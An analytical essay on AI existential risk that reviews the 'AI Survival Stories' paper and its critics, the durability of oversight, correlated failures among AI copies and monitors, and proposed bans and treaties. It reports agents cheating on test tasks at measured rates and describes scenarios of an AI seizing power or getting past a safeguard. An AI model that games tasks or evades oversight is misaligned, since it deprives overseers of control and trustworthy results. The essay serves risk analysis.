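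The gap can look larger on a particular test. The Rundown AI's December 2026 article *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* reports that Ergo, an open-weight model, passed 65 percent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 percent at ten times the cost.

Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a mistaken release adds to the risk permanently. Many people can run models nearly as good as the best, but only a few organizations can train the next generation from scratch. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest.

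Whether a lead in AI protects defenders depends on the kind of danger. A level of skill that is enough to design a pandemic remains enough however good the defenders' systems are, unless they have used their lead to put protections in place. But an AI trying to seize power has to beat the other systems around it, so being a few months behind could be a serious handicap.

Defenders used a lead well in July 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* describes an attack that one researcher and an AI model found on HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, and its designers withdrew the proposal the next day. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. At the slowest rate of price decline in Epoch AI's range, it would cost about $11,000 a year later and $1,200 a year after that. The repair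 was easy because nobody had deployed HAWK yet. If banks had been using it, a few months might not have been enough time to replace it.

Competition can also push a team to take reckless risks even when it is ahead. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026), a draft bachelor's thesis, models two teams racing to build AGI. If the leading team is far enough ahead, it can choose the level of AI use that is best for society and still win. With half that lead, it has to use AI much more heavily to deter its rival, and the chance of survival falls from 67 to 25 percent. These figures are only illustrative because they come from assumed values.

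If the strongest AI system in the world is misaligned, its developer's lead doesn't help, because defenders have no stronger system to use against it. Evidence that careful developers are ahead therefore weakens the spread argument but not the first-try argument.

### Four ways to survive

Most writers on AI risk ask how AI could destroy humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask how humanity could survive. They begin with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Survival requires one of these to be false, and they describe four main ways that could happen:

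- Technical plateau: the science proves too hard, so nobody ever builds an extremely powerful system.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would lead to one.
- Alignment: powerful systems exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: powerful systems with dangerous goals exist, but people reliably detect and disable them.

The period they mean is a few thousand years. They count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction.

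The paper estimates the risk by treating the four stories as layers of protection and multiplying the chances that each fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. The table shows five imaginary people's estimates of the chance that each layer works.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
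| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and his co-authors conclude that the risk of destruction is probably at least 5 percent. Someone who sees an 80 percent chance of at least one of the two plateaus can get below that only by also thinking that, if neither happens, alignment or oversight is more than 75 percent likely to work. When comparing the extremes, Cappelen and his co-authors mistakenly say that the optimist's chance of survival is 6,561 times the pessimist's. That is actually the ratio between their chances of destruction. The chance of survival is 99.99 percent for the optimist and 34 percent for the pessimist.

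In all these results, catastrophe is far from inevitable. Even the pessimist gives humanity about a one-in-three chance of survival. Spread evenly over 3,000 years, the moderate optimist's 6.25 percent risk would be about 0.002 percent a year.

The multiplication is valid, but it is easy to choose the wrong numbers. Suppose people are equally likely to be competent at managing AI, in which case each layer has a 90 percent chance of working, or incompetent, in which case each has a 10 percent chance. Each layer considered alone then has a 50 percent chance of working, but the chance that all four fail is 33 percent, because one layer's failure is evidence of incompetence, which makes the next layer more likely to fail. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues on related grounds that if we have no idea how reliable the layers are, the risk is higher than it first appears. Grossi also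 thinks that unconsidered options and outcomes affect every such estimate.

Cappelen and colleagues raise problems for each story. A technical plateau may not come, because AI can speed up AI research, and even if it does, millions of systems with only human ability might be dangerous together. A ban may fail because every country and company gains from AI while everyone shares the risk. Alignment may fail because AI systems and people will compete for the same scarce resources, and it may not last even if it succeeds. If a superintelligence harmlessly left for space, its makers would try to build another that stayed.

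They think an accident is the most likely route to a ban, though it would have to be large enough to frighten people without killing everyone. In one scenario, a safety system stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Because no city is lost, nobody halts the research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same safeguard and destroys humanity.

Their precedents for bans after accidents include the Hindenburg airship disaster and the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. They admit that no such lesson has lasted a thousand years. The lesson from Three Mile Island lasted less than fifty, since two new reactors entered service in the US state of Georgia in 2023 and 2024.

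### What the critics replied

The journal *Philosophy of AI* published four replies. Rory Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, objects that conflict doesn't have to end in destruction. Countries have clashing goals and seek power without wiping one another out. A father needs some power to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always want more. Svarc also finds some of the cited evidence trivial, such as a model that was supposed to evaluate sums but learned to output a needless question first.

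Cappelen and colleagues answer that countries deter one another because they have comparable power, whereas people and a superintelligence might not. They add that countries might also cause extinction over thousands of years. Both points are fair, but neither meets Svarc's main demand. Many goals give an AI a reason to want some power, but to expect destruction, one must also show that the AI would want enough power, strongly enough, to destroy humanity for it.

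Leonard Dung argues that the four stories leave out other ways humanity could survive. For example, many powerful AI systems might exist, most of them misaligned, with none able to take over because the others would stop it. Omitting such stories makes the estimate too high, so Dung treats it as an upper bound on the risk and suggests pairing it with a lower bound, found by adding up the probabilities of stories of destruction. If a fifth layer had a 20 percent chance of working when the other four failed, the moderate optimist's estimate would fall from 6.25 percent to 5 percent. Cappelen and colleagues accept Dung's scenario as a fifth story and agree that their figure is an upper bound, but they doubt that it is far too high.

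Kate Vredenburgh points to risks that build up gradually, as when a banking system grows fragile over years of small decisions. If a thousand deployments of AI each add a 0.01 percent chance of catastrophe, the total chance is about 9.5 percent, though no single deployment looks alarming enough to stop. Such a danger might also cause no early accident that would prompt a ban.

In the remaining reply, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggest that mass unemployment could supply the political pressure instead. Cappelen and colleagues respond that anger over automation has usually only delayed it. They found one exception in New Jersey, where drivers still may not pump their own petrol.

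### Can oversight last for thousands of years?

*AI Survival Stories* comes closest to an inevitability argument in its case against oversight, which has three main steps. Safety measures depend on fallible bottlenecks, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch, which limit their reliability. Small risks accumulate, so survival over thousands of years requires near-perfect reliability. And although AI can help improve safety, safety and dangerous capabilities will advance unevenly, so dangerous capabilities will repeatedly get ahead.

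A bottleneck sets a minimum yearly risk, and any minimum above zero makes catastrophe certain eventually. Over a few thousand years, though, it matters how large that minimum is. A risk of one in a million a year adds up to 0.3 percent over 3,000 years, while a risk of one in a thousand a year adds up to 95 percent. For a 95 percent chance of survival over the same period, the average risk has to stay below about one in 58,000 a year. That standard is demanding, but nobody has shown that it can't be met.

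The periods of danger are the same as vulnerability windows, so humanity could survive an endless series of them if their risks shrank fast enough. The paper gives good reasons to expect these periods to recur, but much less reason to think they will stay equally dangerous.

Another argument is that as long as powerful systems remain safe, developers will make them more powerful, until they are no longer safe. This is plausible while companies compete and the public sees little danger. But it is a prediction about people's choices, and richer societies may choose to give up more capability for safety.

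In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) extend this line of thought by explicitly assuming that failure is certain. They imagine a rock climber who is sure to fall. Chalk would help her climb higher, so giving it to her only makes the fall worse. Similarly, if an AI system is sure to fail and safety measures delay the failure until the system is more powerful, the measures do harm.

This conclusion may hold even if failure is not certain. Suppose an early failure would kill 10,000 people and a late one would kill 10 million. Safety measures that avoid the early failure but risk the late one save lives on average only if they have more than a 99.9 percent chance of preventing failure altogether.

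However, that calculation assumes that the early failure ends the danger. A climber who breaks her ankle at four feet stops climbing, but an AI industry might pay compensation and carry on, in which case the world would suffer the early failure and still face the late one. Unless there is reason to think that people would stop, the argument doesn't justify withholding help that would prevent the early failure.

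### Small failures and terminal ones

AI systems already fail often in small ways. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026 with figures on how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs. The rate was 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

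If each run has an independent 0.8 percent chance of cheating, the chance of at least one case is 99.97 percent in 1,000 runs and 50 percent in about 86 runs. Failures of this kind are almost certain to happen eventually, and they are likely to happen soon.

Nobody can turn these figures into a rate of catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists some of the barriers between a dangerous capability and irreversible harm. The system's permissions may restrict it, or its makers may never deploy it. People may contain a serious failure, and even a widespread disaster may leave enough people and knowledge to recover. All of these barriers would have to fail for a terminal catastrophe to happen, and almost none of them have failed when an agent cheats on a coding task.

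Survival so far puts only a weak limit on how often misaligned behavior leads to catastrophe. Suppose people run AI agents a billion times a year, an invented figure, and the agents cheat in 0.8 percent of runs. One year with eight million cases of cheating and no terminal catastrophe would be good evidence that fewer than about one case in 2.7 million leads to one. But the limit applies only to present systems in their present jobs. Most of those systems could not end civilization whatever they did, so the limit offers no reassurance about a system that could.

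The figures are slight evidence against the selection argument. The models with the three lowest rates are among the most capable on the market, which one would not expect if competition strongly favoured models that cheat. Five models are too few to settle the matter, and buyers may not have known the rates.

### When copies share a flaw

The 99.97 percent figure assumes that runs are independent, and runs of the same model often aren't. A model that cheated in 20 percent of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also average 0.8 percent. Someone whose work resembled the one bad scenario would probably see cheating within a few runs, while someone whose work resembled only the others might never see any.

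Shared flaws can make a catastrophe less likely or more likely, depending on how many systems have to fail to cause it. When a single failure is enough, assuming that systems with shared flaws fail independently exaggerates the danger. Suppose a million AI systems each have a one in a million chance of a fatal failure this year. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 63 percent. If they are copies with the same flaw and all fail in the same circumstances, the chance is one in a million.

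Assuming independence understates the risk when several systems guard against the same failure. Ten independent monitors that each miss one attack in ten would all miss only one in ten billion, but ten copies of one monitor could all miss the same one in ten. Dung's story of many AI systems restraining one another has this weakness. If each of ten systems has a 30 percent chance of being aligned and their makers' mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one is aligned is about 97 percent. If the makers all make the same mistakes, it falls to 30 percent.

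Buying models from different companies may help less than one would hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of more than 350 models, Kim, Garg and colleagues found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

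A developer who finds a flaw in one copy of an AI can correct it in every copy. This helps only if the flaw shows up before it causes a catastrophe. If the trigger is a real chance to seize power, years might pass before any copy gets that chance, and then many copies might get it at once.

### Does surviving the first superintelligence end the danger?

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a transition risk, which the world faces once, when somebody builds the first superintelligence. The case against lasting oversight concerns a state risk, which continues for as long as powerful AI exists. AI probably poses both. Even if the first superintelligence is well aligned, another developer can build a second one that isn't. The first could contain the danger only by preventing later misaligned systems or reliably defeating them. It would then be a protective institution with enormous power, and its own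 aims would have to stay sound for as long as the danger lasted.

An aligned AI would also have to hand over safely to its successors. Researchers are already working on ways for weaker, trusted systems to check stronger ones. If every handover carries the same small chance of letting a fatally misaligned system through, good alignment has only postponed the catastrophe. The handovers have to keep getting safer for survival to last.

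*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* gives a reason to expect improvement. Developers might run the equivalent of 10,000 of the best and most trustworthy researchers at ten times human speed, which would produce 50,000 researcher-years of work in six months. But if all 10,000 are copies of one system, they may share its blind spots, and adding more copies would not help with a problem they all miss.

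Yampolskiy notes that Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, may prevent an AI from proving that it or its successors are safe. Engineers can't prove that a bridge will stand for ever either, and when one AI hands over to its successor, a low and falling risk of failure matters more than a proof.

### What a ban or a treaty would have to do

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress, but it has not become law. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason magazine's November 2026 article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*.

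An American ban could stop some of the leading developers, but it would defeat the spread argument only if other countries joined and the ban still worked as training became cheaper. If a dangerous system cost $10 billion to train today and the cost halved every year, it would cost about $10 million in ten years and $10,000 in twenty. So governments would also have to slow the research that makes training cheaper, or control the specialized chips that training requires.

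A temporary ban on building superintelligence could be worthwhile. Suppose that building it now carries a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, that 50 years of safety research would cut this to 5 percent, and that each year of a ban carries a 0.5 percent chance that somebody breaks it with fatal results. The world would have a 78 percent chance of surviving the 50 years, and a 74 percent chance of surviving both the ban and the building of superintelligence afterward, compared with 50 percent if it went ahead now. If nobody used the time for research, the overall chance would fall to 39 percent, and the ban would have made things worse.

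Casar has since said that a priority for the next Congress is a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. The leading companies already use AI to write most of their code, so legislators would have to decide how much human direction makes the work acceptable, and inspectors would need a way to verify that direction inside the companies.

Britain is trying to get an international agreement first. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin improving itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office set out the plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, beneficial use and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

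The United States and China both belong to the G20, so a compact could cover most of the leading developers. A statement of principles would not lower the hazard rate by itself. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and still ran a secret weapons programme. The independent checks would need to cover military systems and the models that companies use internally before release, where a first superintelligence would probably appear.

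Disclosing incidents could help sooner, because developers whose systems shared a flaw could correct it before it caused serious harm. In the scenario where a safeguard saves a city in 2030 and nobody changes course, a public report of how close the city came to destruction might persuade people to stop the research.
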